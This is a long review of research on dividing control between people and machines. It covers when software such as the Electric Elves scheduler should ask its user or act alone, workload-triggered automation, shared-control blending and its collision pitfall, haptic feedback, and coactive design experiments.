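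Friday chose when to ask its user, but the user could limit its choices by adding constraints, which was easier than stating probabilities. Users could forbid or require a state or an action. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user who always answered questions at the office could forbid it from acting alone while they were there. The algorithm also ruled out earlier actions that might lead to a forbidden state. In one version of the meeting problem, ten constraints combined from different users eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states.

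Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings moved or were cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. None of the four failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

Seven months of daily use is stronger evidence than a short laboratory trial. But the users belonged to the research group that built the system, and nobody ran the old version alongside the new one for comparison. Scerri and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't establish whether Friday's decisions were the best possible, because users' opinions were subjective.

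To test whether complex strategies would be useful elsewhere, the researchers generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. When delay did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to give control to the best decision maker and leave it there. When the harm from delay grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to give that decision maker a brief chance and then take control back. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful between these two extremes.

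The 70% figure depends on how the researchers drew their random numbers. Every team also included an agent that could answer instantly but made worse decisions than anyone else, which favors asking someone better first and keeping that agent in reserve. Some real decisions are much more regular than these random cases. For deciding when to stop taking bids from possible presenters, three lines of code for "ask, then act" gave nearly the same results as the full decision process.

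### Triggers based on workload and performance

Friday had to estimate whether a person would answer. Adaptive automation more often depends on an estimate of how well the person is coping. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe four basic triggers, which designers can also combine:

- a critical event, such as an attack that activates all of an aircraft's defenses
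- a drop in the operator's measured performance
- a physiological sign of overload, such as a change in heart rate
- a model's prediction that operators will struggle at a certain point in the mission.

Transfers of control triggered by an event or a prediction are easy to plan for, but these triggers don't account for whether a particular operator needs help. Performance measures do, but they may take from tens of seconds to many minutes to show a problem. Physiological signals are faster, but as of 2007 researchers had not yet shown that they were reliable in rough field conditions.

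Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which poor performance could trigger automation. Participants used a drone to identify targets, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered messages and watched a map for changes to its icons. In the adaptive condition, software took over target identification only if a participant noticed fewer than half of the icon changes. In the static condition, it took over at a set point regardless of performance, and in the manual condition it never took over.

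Once automation could start, participants noticed more changes with either kind of automation than without it, and they did best with the adaptive kind. Both kinds also reduced workload. Since the test used icon changes as the trigger, improvement on that measure alone might not mean much, but answers to separate questions about enemy threats followed a similar pattern, which suggests a broader gain in situation awareness.

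In an earlier study of military air traffic controllers, Hilburn and colleagues tested a tool that recommended descent paths for aircraft. Measurements of pupil size and heart rate showed that the controllers had a lower workload when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always available.

Estimates of the operator's mental state are still imperfect. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a method that uses eye tracking and behavior to classify an operator's situation awareness as high or low. It was 74% accurate in a simulated task with two robots. With about one judgment in four wrong, a machine that used this method to decide when to transfer control could take work from an attentive operator or leave an inattentive one without help.

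### Who should start the switch

Experiments have also compared letting the machine start a change of control with letting the person start it. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) calls adjustable autonomy "sliding autonomy". In the study, three robots at Carnegie Mellon University built a square frame from beams and connectors. One carried the cameras, one was a crane that held each connector still, and one used its arm to insert the beams.

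In system-initiative mode, the robots could ask for help but the operator couldn't interrupt them. In mixed-initiative mode, the operator could also take control at any time. The researchers compared these two modes with full autonomy and with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robots by remote control throughout.

The software decided when to ask by comparing how long the robot and the person would probably take. It kept records of each one's speed and success on every subtask, and calculated:

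expected time = P(success) × time to succeed + P(failure) × (time to fail + expected time still needed)

The software gave the next attempt at a subtask to the robot or the person, whichever had the lower expected time. The calculation included earlier failures on the same subtask, because a robot that had failed once was more likely to fail again. The software could also divide a subtask. For example, the robot could push a beam into place while the person judged when it was fully in, which the cameras sometimes couldn't determine.

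Successful attempts to attach a beam took an average of 437 to 492 seconds in the modes with some autonomy and 729 to 911 seconds by teleoperation. The robots succeeded 75% of the time on their own, compared with 96% under teleoperation. Both forms of sliding autonomy were about as fast as full autonomy, generally succeeded more often, and involved roughly half the reported workload of teleoperation.

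Mixed initiative had a higher success rate than system initiative, but this may be because the operators were watching more closely rather than because they could interrupt. They watched constantly in mixed-initiative mode, while in system-initiative mode they worked on another task with their screens off until a robot asked for help. For one operator, system initiative was no more successful than full autonomy, perhaps because robots can ask for help only with failures they detect. Sellner and colleagues tested only two operators, both members of the project, because novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training.

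Chiou and colleagues tested more people with a simpler machine. Sixteen participants guided a simulated robot through a maze and back, either steering it with a joypad or clicking on a destination and letting it drive. In one part of the maze, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser sensor. In another, participants had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving.

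The switching software compared the robot's speed with the speed an ideal planner would choose on a map without unexpected obstacles. The first version switched modes whenever the average shortfall exceeded 0.07 meters per second, regardless of who was driving. In a pilot test, it switched too often to be useful. The next version used more gradual boundaries between small and large errors, and did not switch while the robot was reversing, since whoever was driving was probably already trying to correct the problem.

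| | Only the person switches | Either switches | Only the machine switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 418.5 | 374.2 | 392.3 |
| Reported workload (lower is easier) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches per trial | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Collisions per trial | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The differences in time were statistically significant, but those in collisions were not. People did worst in the trials where only they could switch, but practice may explain some or all of the later improvement, because those trials took place seven months before the others, with the same people in the same maze. When either side could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, so its switching is less likely to explain the 44 seconds saved.

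The comparison between the other two arrangements is more reliable, because participants tried both in the same experiment and in varying order. Letting the person switch control as well as the machine saved about 18 seconds but increased the workload participants reported. Some of the benefit of letting the machine switch may also come from reassurance. One participant said that even if they neglected the robot completely, "at least it will do something meaningful."

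People don't switch between manual and autonomous control only to improve performance. Those who switched often in one experiment also did so in the other, and the number of switches was not clearly related to how well they performed. Chiou's (2017) thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control*, describes one operator who switched 37 times in a trial, repeatedly taking control briefly where he thought the robot was driving badly, such as at sharp corners. Software that learns when to switch by copying operators may also learn such habits.

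### Predicting whether the person will step in

Some newer systems learn their switching rules by trial and error. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) cites one that divides tasks among several people and robots and chooses their autonomy modes. It outperformed fixed levels of autonomy. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead derives a rule mathematically. The rule's main innovation is to include the chance that the operator will intervene without being asked.

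Suppose the machine has control, and the future loss would be Δ higher if it kept control than if the person took over. Taking over adds h to the loss, for the person's effort and attention. If the person tries to take over without a request, the transfer happens with probability p, which Banik and Hovakimyan call the override propensity. A request from the machine adds a further a to the loss but makes the transfer certain.

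Relying on the person to step in unprompted gains pΔ − h on average, so it is worthwhile if Δ is greater than h/p. Requesting a takeover gains Δ − h − a, which is better than relying on the person if Δ is greater than a/(1 − p). The team should therefore rely on the person to step in unprompted only when Δ is between h/p and a/(1 − p). This range exists only if p is at least h/(h + a).

In the test, h was 0.3 and a was 0.2, so the threshold for p was 0.6. When an operator's p was 0.7, relying on an unprompted takeover made sense if Δ was between about 0.43 and 0.67. When p was 0.3, it never made sense, so the machine had to either ask or carry on alone.

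Banik and Hovakimyan simulated a drone descending to a target height over three seconds, with one controller representing the human and another the machine. Their rule for switching control had an average score of 40.5, where lower is better. Constant human control scored 43.2, constant machine control 45.6, and switching whenever the error passed a threshold 55.3. Their rule's score was 6% lower than constant human control's and 11% lower than constant machine control's, while switching at a threshold did worse than never switching.

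No real person took part, and the rule had the correct value of p for each moment in advance. For actual use, Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p from how often the operator overrides the machine. A low count could mean that the operator is inattentive or that the machine has been doing well. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that an operator who receives a request always takes over. Scerri and colleagues instead began with the problem of a person who doesn't answer.

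### Surprises, wrong models and changed habits

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that early systems limit unexpected mode changes by either asking the operator's permission before increasing automation or announcing the change and letting the operator veto it. They would let the software act without permission only for specific tactical or safety responses. If the operator is absent or too overwhelmed to respond, software that needs permission stays in its current mode, while software that only offers a veto switches anyway.

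Clear announcements reduce the surprise. Chiou and colleagues' software sounded an alarm, spoke the name of the new mode and displayed a notice. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) proposes that each transfer follow a defined procedure that specifies the system's state before and after.

Operators may not want a switch even when it is well announced. When Chiou and colleagues moved to a physical robot, they found that the operator and the software could compete for control. Given their speed measure, this might happen when an operator deliberately stops the robot to look at something. The software registers a large shortfall in speed and may switch to autonomous driving, and the operator then has to take control back, perhaps repeatedly. Software that recognized why the robot had stopped would avoid this, but Chiou and colleagues list such awareness of context as an unsolved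 problem.

A wrong model of the person does more damage under some strategies than others. In the worked example, suppose the machine's model puts the average reply time at 5 minutes, but the true average is 20. If the machine waits indefinitely, its result falls from the expected 7.29 to −2.13. If it plans to buy time and then take control back, it still gets 6.56, the best result of the four strategies. But taking control back can be worse than waiting if the machine's model overestimates the value of its own decision, which is why the five-minute time-out was dangerous. If that decision is really worth −20 because it might cancel an important meeting, taking control back at minute 10 yields only 5.94 with a person who does reply in 5 minutes on average, and waiting indefinitely is better.

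Sellner and colleagues found other errors in their own model of the operator. When an operator tried to hand a subtask back, the software usually returned it immediately, because it repeated its calculation and reached the same answer. The software also ignored how busy the operator was, so several robots could ask for help at once. When control changed hands near the end of a subtask, the software credited the new controller with finishing quickly, although the previous one had done most of the work. Good operators could suffer most from such a system, because the robots interrupted operators with better records more often.

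People also adjust to the machine. Some Electric Elves users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. They were working around the software's errors, so their behavior no longer showed what they would have done without it. A system that keeps learning from such behavior could become more confident in a rule that its users dislike. A machine can adapt more deliberately. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes a robot arm that estimates how willing its user is to change goals, guides flexible users toward a better strategy, and follows the preferences of the rest.

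### Strategies for software agents

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, November 2026) proposed using transfer-of-control strategies for assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In an example that users of Electric Elves would have recognized, an assistant with access to someone's calendar and email has to organize a busy week. It might reasonably move a routine appointment without asking, but not cancel an important meeting.

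Mirsky and colleagues argue that such an assistant may have to wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, as well as act or request approval. It also has to allow for slow replies and actions already under way. Asking for approval at every step would burden the user, who may find the assistant more trouble than it is worth. Passing a decision to a person also achieves little if they lack the time, background or expertise to make it.

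The older methods would need considerable changes. Friday had a short list of possible actions, and its designers could estimate what each was worth. A language-model assistant can use many different tools, often with uncertain results, and it may misunderstand the original instruction, in which case even a mathematically optimal strategy is useless to the user. Mirsky and colleagues therefore want the calculation to include the assistant's permissions, the person's availability, and whether an action can be reversed. They would also let users limit the assistant's tools and resources without specifying every action, much as Friday's users kept their lunch hours free.

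This research proposal leaves open how an assistant would reliably estimate the quality of its own decisions. Reversible actions could make those estimates less critical. If an assistant provisionally reserves a meeting time or saves an email as a draft, a user who replies late can still change the decision. This gives the user more time to respond without leaving the task undone.

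## Human and machine control at the same time

A transfer of control can go wrong at the moment of exchange, but there is no such moment if the person and the machine both control the task continuously. If the software correcting a robot arm's movement fails, the person steering the arm already has a hand on the stick and a feel for how the arm is moving.

The main argument for shared control is that people and machines need to understand each other. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) traces persistent problems with automation to a lack of this understanding, and notes that design guidelines commonly call for continuous interaction, with the person keeping final authority. A car that adds a gentle force to the steering wheel fits this description, but one that does all the steering until it meets trouble does not. Researchers still disagree about whether sharing control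 is better than trading it, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) debates the pitfalls.

Most shared-control systems repeat three steps many times a second. The software infers what the person is trying to do, computes its own action for that goal, and combines that action with the person's command.

### Inferring the goal

Telling the machine the goal isn't always practical. Javdani (2017) points out that many goals lie on a continuum, such as where to put down an object or how large a bite of food to cut, so people can't specify them precisely. The software therefore has to infer the goal from the person's movements.

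The simplest guess is the nearest object. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this method "amnesic" because it ignores how the hand got to where it is. Their alternative compares the person's path with the most efficient path to each object:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−extra cost)

To find a goal's extra cost, the software adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best route from the current position to the goal, then subtracts the cost of the best route from the start to the goal. The higher the extra cost, the less likely the goal is.

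Suppose a bottle stands 100 cm straight ahead of a robot's hand, and a cup stands 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. The person moves the hand 40 cm straight ahead. The cup is now 30 cm away and the bottle 60 cm, so the amnesic method chooses the cup. But the hand would travel 70 cm in total to reach the cup this way, instead of the direct 50 cm, while its path to the bottle has no detour. If the two were equally likely at first and each 10 cm of detour divides an object's likelihood by e, the bottle is now e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the cup, and the software gives it a probability of 88%.

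When Dragan and Srinivasa applied both methods to recorded movements, the method with memory identified the right object significantly more of the time. It had trouble when two objects were in line with the starting point, because a slight deviation made it favor the farther one. Some people also moved the arm one joint at a time, which a model of efficient movement doesn't describe well.

The software also has to ignore its own contribution when it estimates the person's goal. If it moves the hand toward the cup and then treats that movement as evidence that the person wants the cup, it becomes more confident in its own guess. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids this by basing the estimate only on the person's inputs.

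### Combining the commands

The standard way to combine the two commands, called policy blending, is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_robot

Here u is the command the robot carries out, and α is the machine's share, from 0 to 1. If the person commands the arm to move forward at 8 cm per second, the machine commands 4, and α is 0.25, the arm moves at 7. Switching control back and forth is the special case in which α is always 0 or 1, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes.

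Some designs keep α constant. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes one that sets it to 0.5 by rule of thumb. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on the software's confidence in its prediction. In their experiment, they calculated confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50 cm, confidence is 0.8 at 10 cm and zero at 60 cm.

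*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) adds that α should reflect both the user's characteristics and the software's confidence in the user. In an exploratory study for Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project, people with and without spinal cord injuries adjusted the blending function by describing the changes they wanted.

The 2012 experiment tested how strongly α should respond to confidence. Eight students controlled a robot's arm by moving their own and tried to grasp the farther of two objects. In timid mode, α rose with confidence but leveled off before the robot took full control. In aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Each student used both modes on easy and hard grasps, with the robot's prediction either right or initially wrong.

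| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy grasp | About the same | Timid mode faster |
| Hard grasp | Aggressive mode faster | Timid mode faster |

Aggressive help was faster than timid help for every student when the grasp was hard and the robot predicted correctly. Across all the tasks, however, it took 19.4 seconds longer, and the average task took only about 28 seconds. The experiment deliberately made the robot wrong half the time, which is probably more often than a useful product would be. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time.

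People usually noticed a wrong prediction and moved against the robot, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. Most preferred whichever mode was faster, but on easy grasps some chose the slightly slower timid help because they felt more in control.

These results may explain why earlier studies disagreed. You and Hauser found that people preferred full autonomy for a complicated planning task, while Kim and colleagues found that people preferred manual control for grasping objects. Autonomy saved much more time in the planning task than in grasping.

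### When two safe commands cause a collision

Blending can combine two safe paths into an unsafe one, a well-known flaw that can occur even when the software has inferred the right goal. Suppose a robot is driving toward a pillar and will hit it if the robot's center passes within 0.5 meters of the pillar's center. The person steers to pass 0.8 meters to the left of the pillar's center, and the machine steers to pass 0.8 meters to the right. Both paths clear the pillar, but with α at 0.5, their average goes straight into it.

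Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The robot passes 0.8 × (2α − 1) meters to the right of the pillar's center, so it crashes at any α between about 0.19 and 0.81. Below that range the machine contributes very little, and above it the machine overrides the person's good choice.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) shows that averaging is the best method when the person and the machine each have only one plausible path, but generally not when either has several, however the designer measures agreement between them. Trautman proposes that the machine consider several safe paths and weigh each one's quality against its distance from what the person seems to want. In the pillar example, the machine may rate a path on the right slightly higher than a safe path on the left, but the person's steering makes the left path the better joint choice. The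 paper gives a mathematical argument but no experiments.

A simulation supports the warning, though. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes an automated search for situations in which shared control fails. In the search, blending the human's and the robot's commands caused collisions when the two pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle, even with a nearly perfect simulated human.

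One partial solution is to reduce α when the commands disagree, so that the person gets more control. This helps if the two paths are far apart, but two nearly identical commands can still steer the machine to opposite sides of a thin post.

Another approach is to check the command after blending. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that limits how fast a robot arm can approach an obstacle, and the limit gets stricter as the arm gets closer. The filter changes the joint movements to satisfy this limit while following the blended command as closely as possible. Because it works in small steps with approximate calculations, brief violations still occur.

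Ten people tested the new obstacle-avoidance filter in virtual reality, using a robot arm to move three cubes into a basket among obstacles. The test compared the filter with a softer penalty for getting close to obstacles and with no obstacle avoidance, each with and without assistance toward the goal. Assistance without the filter tended to increase collisions. The filter reduced collisions, and there were fewest when people used it without assistance. Most people's first choice was either no help at all or assistance with the filter, but the differences in overall ratings were not statistically significant.

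A filter that stops the robot from hitting a pillar doesn't necessarily steer it to one side. If the blended command points at the pillar's center, the robot may just stop in front of it. In *A Model Predictive Control Approach To Blending In Shared Control*, Jabbour, Vulliez and colleagues (2026) likewise object that conventional blending doesn't guarantee a feasible result, and they build the blend with a method that plans ahead.

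### Planning for several goals at once

Javdani and colleagues drop the separate averaging step. Their software keeps a probability for every possible goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of that action if this is the goal

Each cost covers both the next movement and the rest of the task. Calculating it exactly is generally impractical, because the software would have to consider everything the person might do later and what those actions would reveal about the goal. Instead, the software calculates the cost as if the goal will be known after the next step. This shortcut, called hindsight optimization, makes the calculation fast enough to respond to a joystick, but with it the robot never moves just to gather information about the person's goal.

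Suppose a cup is 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the left, and a bottle is 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. At first, both are equally likely to be the goal. Moving the hand 1 cm forward brings it about 0.8 cm closer to both objects, while moving it 1 cm left brings it about 0.6 cm closer to the cup and 0.6 cm farther from the bottle. The software therefore helps the hand move forward, whereas a system that helps only when one goal is likely enough would do nothing. If the probability of the cup rises to 90%, moving 1 cm left brings the hand an expected 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48 cm closer to the goal. The software then helps the hand move forward and to the left. If the cup were certain to be the goal, the software would help the hand move straight toward it.

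This approach can avoid the pillar because it scores the movement that the robot will make. Blending combines two safe commands into a third without checking whether that one is safe. If the cost function penalizes collisions heavily for every goal, driving at the pillar scores badly whichever goal the person has. However, Javdani and colleagues left obstacles out of their cost function, so their experiment didn't test this advantage.

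In that experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with hindsight optimization and once with blending. They were significantly faster and used significantly less joystick input with hindsight optimization. Yet they tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant hindsight optimization. This preference was not statistically significant.

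The joystick records suggest a reason. Some people who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it toward the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, apparently because it was approaching the object in a way they hadn't intended. Javdani and colleagues show one such person's record, and even that person was faster with the robot's help. One participant disliked the feeling that the system had a mind of its own, while another began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Each person made only three recorded grasps with each method, so the experiment can't show whether the preference would have lasted.

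Hindsight optimization may also have been faster partly because it assisted from the starting position, while the blending system gave no help until the hand was close to an object.

### Feeling the machine through the controls

When software blends commands internally, the person may push the stick left and see the robot go straight, without knowing why. In haptic shared control, the machine instead applies force to the stick or steering wheel, and the resulting position becomes the command. The person can feel what the machine is doing and push back, a little like a rider and horse who both feel the tension in the reins.

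A simple model treats the machine as a spring that pulls the stick toward its preferred position, x_robot. The person's arm acts as another spring, which pulls toward x_human. If their stiffnesses are k_robot and k_human, the stick comes to rest at:

x = (k_human × x_human + k_robot × x_robot) / (k_human + k_robot)

This is the blending formula again, with α equal to k_robot / (k_human + k_robot), but the person can now change α at any moment by tightening their grip. If both springs are equally stiff, α is 0.5. If the person then makes their arm four times as stiff, α falls to 0.2.

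The pillar is still a danger, since the two forces can cancel and leave the stick in the middle. However, the person feels the conflict immediately and can overpower the machine if the designer has kept the machine's force low enough. *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) reports that such forces work well for immediate corrections because they trigger fast reflexes, but that adding visual cues to them doesn't always improve performance.

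*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) tested guidance that conveys the robot's intention to the operator, using both a force-feedback device and an ordinary joystick. Seven participants preferred the force-feedback device for its physical feedback, and five preferred the joystick because it was simple and familiar from gaming.

Reproducing realistic forces also requires good sensors and motors, and can increase the operator's workload. Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, therefore use wristbands that squeeze or vibrate in abstract patterns. Some patterns confirm that a step has worked, and others signal an exception. The wristbands are simpler to build, but pushing against one doesn't move the robot, so the operator needs another way to overrule it.

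### Learned assistance and new displays

Newer systems learn to infer goals from data instead of relying on a formula for efficient movement. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews such systems for people who control a cursor or robotic arm with signals from their muscles or brain. These signals are noisy and vary between people, and over time in the same person. Neural networks can interpret them accurately with enough training data, but they are hard to inspect and less reliable for intentions that weren't in the data. Methods that calculate probabilities are easier to understand, but they depend on an accurate model of the person.

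A learned policy can also replace the blending formula. It takes the person's input as an observation, along with the positions of the robot and nearby objects, and chooses the action. The policy can give more useful help than a fixed average, but the user has no α to turn down unless the designer adds one.

Models trained on large collections of images and text may help with unfamiliar objects and goals. Vision-language models can locate an object from a description. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* cites work in which software that recognized intent from vision alone, with no training on the task, reduced operators' effort. The paper's system takes apart car batteries. The operator types a request, and language models turn it into an ordered list of parts to remove. A separate filter rejects any part that the cameras haven't detected, and the operator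 can edit the list or take control.

Language models are better suited to choosing the goal than to blending each movement. In the battery system, the network connection alone, between the system and the computer running the language model, added 200 milliseconds of delay. Guler and colleagues' controller updated its command 90 times a second, or about every 11 milliseconds. A practical design could let the slower model identify the goal while a faster controller helps the hand reach it.

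Extended-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the person's view, could show the inferred goal before the robot acts on it. In *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) propose displaying who controls what, which actions await approval, and how to override them. In one scenario, a robot helps a nurse lift a patient's leg. Its planned movement might avoid any collision but pass too close to the patient's face, and a preview would let the nurse change it. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial. Grubert and colleagues also warn that the headset could show more plans than people can take in.

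### Responsibility, delay and several machines

Shared control can make it harder to decide who is responsible for an accident. In the pillar example, the person and the software each chose a safe path, but a designer chose the weight α, and combining the two commands with that weight caused the crash. Investigators could reconstruct what happened from a recording of both commands and α, but the operator may not know at the time how much control they have. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, some people followed the aggressive robot's movements without realizing that they were no longer in control. α can reduce an operator's authority without any visible change, which conflicts with Miller's principle that authority should match responsibility. Force feedback helps because a person who has to push harder knows that the machine is resisting.

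Long signal delays are a more basic obstacle, because blending needs a steady stream of human input about the current situation, which an operator on Earth can't give a rover on Mars. Shorter delays are manageable. *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) reports that blending could prevent collisions and improve performance without a complete transfer of control, based on a user study with 14 people in two environments that were new to both them and the software. Force feedback is more sensitive to delay, because a late force pushes on a hand that has already moved and can make the controls oscillate, although astronauts in orbit have used it to operate robots on Earth.

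Shared control also requires the operator's constant attention, so one person can't share control of many machines at once. For an operator with several robot arms, Grubert and colleagues favor giving high-level instructions and taking close control of one arm when its task becomes difficult, while the others can keep working by themselves. But the operator then joins a task that is already under way, which requires the handover that continuous sharing avoids.

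## Designing for interdependence instead of levels of autonomy

Trading and sharing control both treat autonomy as an amount that designers divide between a person and a machine. Researchers centered on the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) think this is the wrong starting point. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) emphasize the new work that automation creates for people. A household robot may do a chore by itself, but someone now has to set its goals, check its progress and correct it.

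A guide dog also creates new work for the blind person it helps. The dog finds a way around obstacles, but the person has to direct where it goes. A scale of autonomy records what the dog took over, but not the work of directing it.

Bradshaw and colleagues also object that "autonomy" mixes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, with self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than their engineers let them do, because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Even when designers balance the two, people may struggle to work with a capable machine if they can't follow what it is doing.

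Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who introduced their alternative in *Coactive Design*, criticize supervisory control, adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative as "autonomy-centered" because all three concentrate on who gets which task. They compare playing a solo with playing the same music in a duet. The notes may be identical, but a duet player also has to listen and adjust to the other player.

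This criticism is a little too broad. The Electric Elves software postponed meetings to give people time to answer, which is a form of coordination. But its designers organized the problem around who should make each decision, whereas the IHMC group wants to begin with what the parties need from each other.

### How coactive design works

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned the idea into a method in a longer paper, also called *Coactive Design*. They call a robot or person dependent when they lack something an activity requires, such as a skill, knowledge or enough battery power. Interdependence is the set of relationships the parties use to manage such dependencies. It is "hard" when the task can't succeed without help, as when a robot that can't open doors needs someone who can. It is "soft" when help only makes the work faster or more reliable, as when one party warns another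 that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft interdependence.

The method has five steps, which designers repeat as the system develops:

1. Break the task into subtasks and list the capacities each one requires, including sensing, knowledge, decisions and physical actions.
2. List everyone who could perform each subtask and, for each possible performer, everyone who could support them.
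3. Rate each party's ability to perform or support, using four colors.
4. Choose which combinations the system will support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
5. Build something that meets those requirements, then check how it affects the rest of the table.

The colors have different meanings for the performer and the supporter:

| Color | Performer | Supporter |
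|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Can supply help that the task requires |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

A yellow performer paired with a yellow supporter therefore shows where cooperation could prevent errors. A green performer with a red supporter has to work alone, so engineers should focus on making that performer reliable.

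The requirements in the fourth step fall under three headings. Observability means each party can see what is relevant about the other's state and knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. Directability means each party can influence the other by a command, a suggestion or a warning. Too much information can be as harmful as too little.

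### One row for turning a valve

Suppose an operator and a humanoid robot have to close a valve in a damaged building. One subtask is to put the robot's hand on the valve's wheel, and one capacity it requires is knowing exactly where the wheel is. Locating the wheel can be difficult. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes how the robot's laser scanner produced false points that trailed from the edges of a valve back to the wall.

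| Required capacity | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the wheel precisely | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

The robot is rated yellow as a performer because the false points sometimes make its estimate wrong. The operator is rated yellow as a supporter because they can compare the scan with the camera image and correct the estimate. If the operator locates the wheel instead, they are also rated yellow as a performer, since depth is hard to judge on a screen. The robot can support them with distance measurements.

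If the designers choose to have the robot perform and the operator support, the row leads to three requirements:

- Observability: the operator needs to see the camera image, the scan and the robot's estimate of the wheel's position together.
- Predictability: the robot has to display where it will put its hand, and pause before moving.
- Directability: the operator needs a way to move the estimate, and the robot's planning software has to use the corrected position.

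On the ten-level scale, this arrangement might be level 6, because the robot proceeds unless the operator objects in time. An engineer could learn the permission rule from that label, but not that the operator needs depth information or a way to correct the robot's estimate.

The extra detail takes work. If designers consider each team member as a performer, with all the others as supporters, a row needs four ratings for one person and one robot but 25 for a team of five. They can reduce the number by grouping identical robots under one role. They also have to redo ratings as the system improves. For example, an operator rated as unable to locate a valve needs a new rating once somebody builds a video link.

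### More autonomy in Blocks World for Teams

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that tested whether more autonomy always helps a team. Each of 24 participants played Blocks World for Teams with a software partner. In this computer game, players collect colored blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The two players couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in their current room.

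Each participant played with four versions of the partner. In the first, the participant had to command every action, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second combined some of these actions into single commands. In the third, the participant named a color and the partner decided where to search. The fourth needed only one command to complete the task, and chose which block to fetch next.

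The partner never made a mistake in its own work, so overtrust couldn't explain a bad result. But it reported only that it had finished a task, not what it had seen or which block it was looking for.

As the partner's autonomy increased, participants found it less demanding but had more trouble understanding and anticipating its actions. Both trends were statistically significant. The most autonomous partner also blocked the participant from entering a room more often. It was almost the only version that caused both players to hold blocks of the same color, which wasted effort because the team needed only one of each. Participants lost ten blocks, five of them with this partner, but ten is too few to support much of a conclusion.

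The results for overall speed are weaker. Average completion times improved and then worsened as autonomy increased, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of participants (20 of 24) were not fastest with the most autonomous partner, but 18 would be expected if the level of autonomy made no difference. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that high autonomy slowed teams down, though it does show that the partner's idle time can fall sharply without a clear gain in speed.

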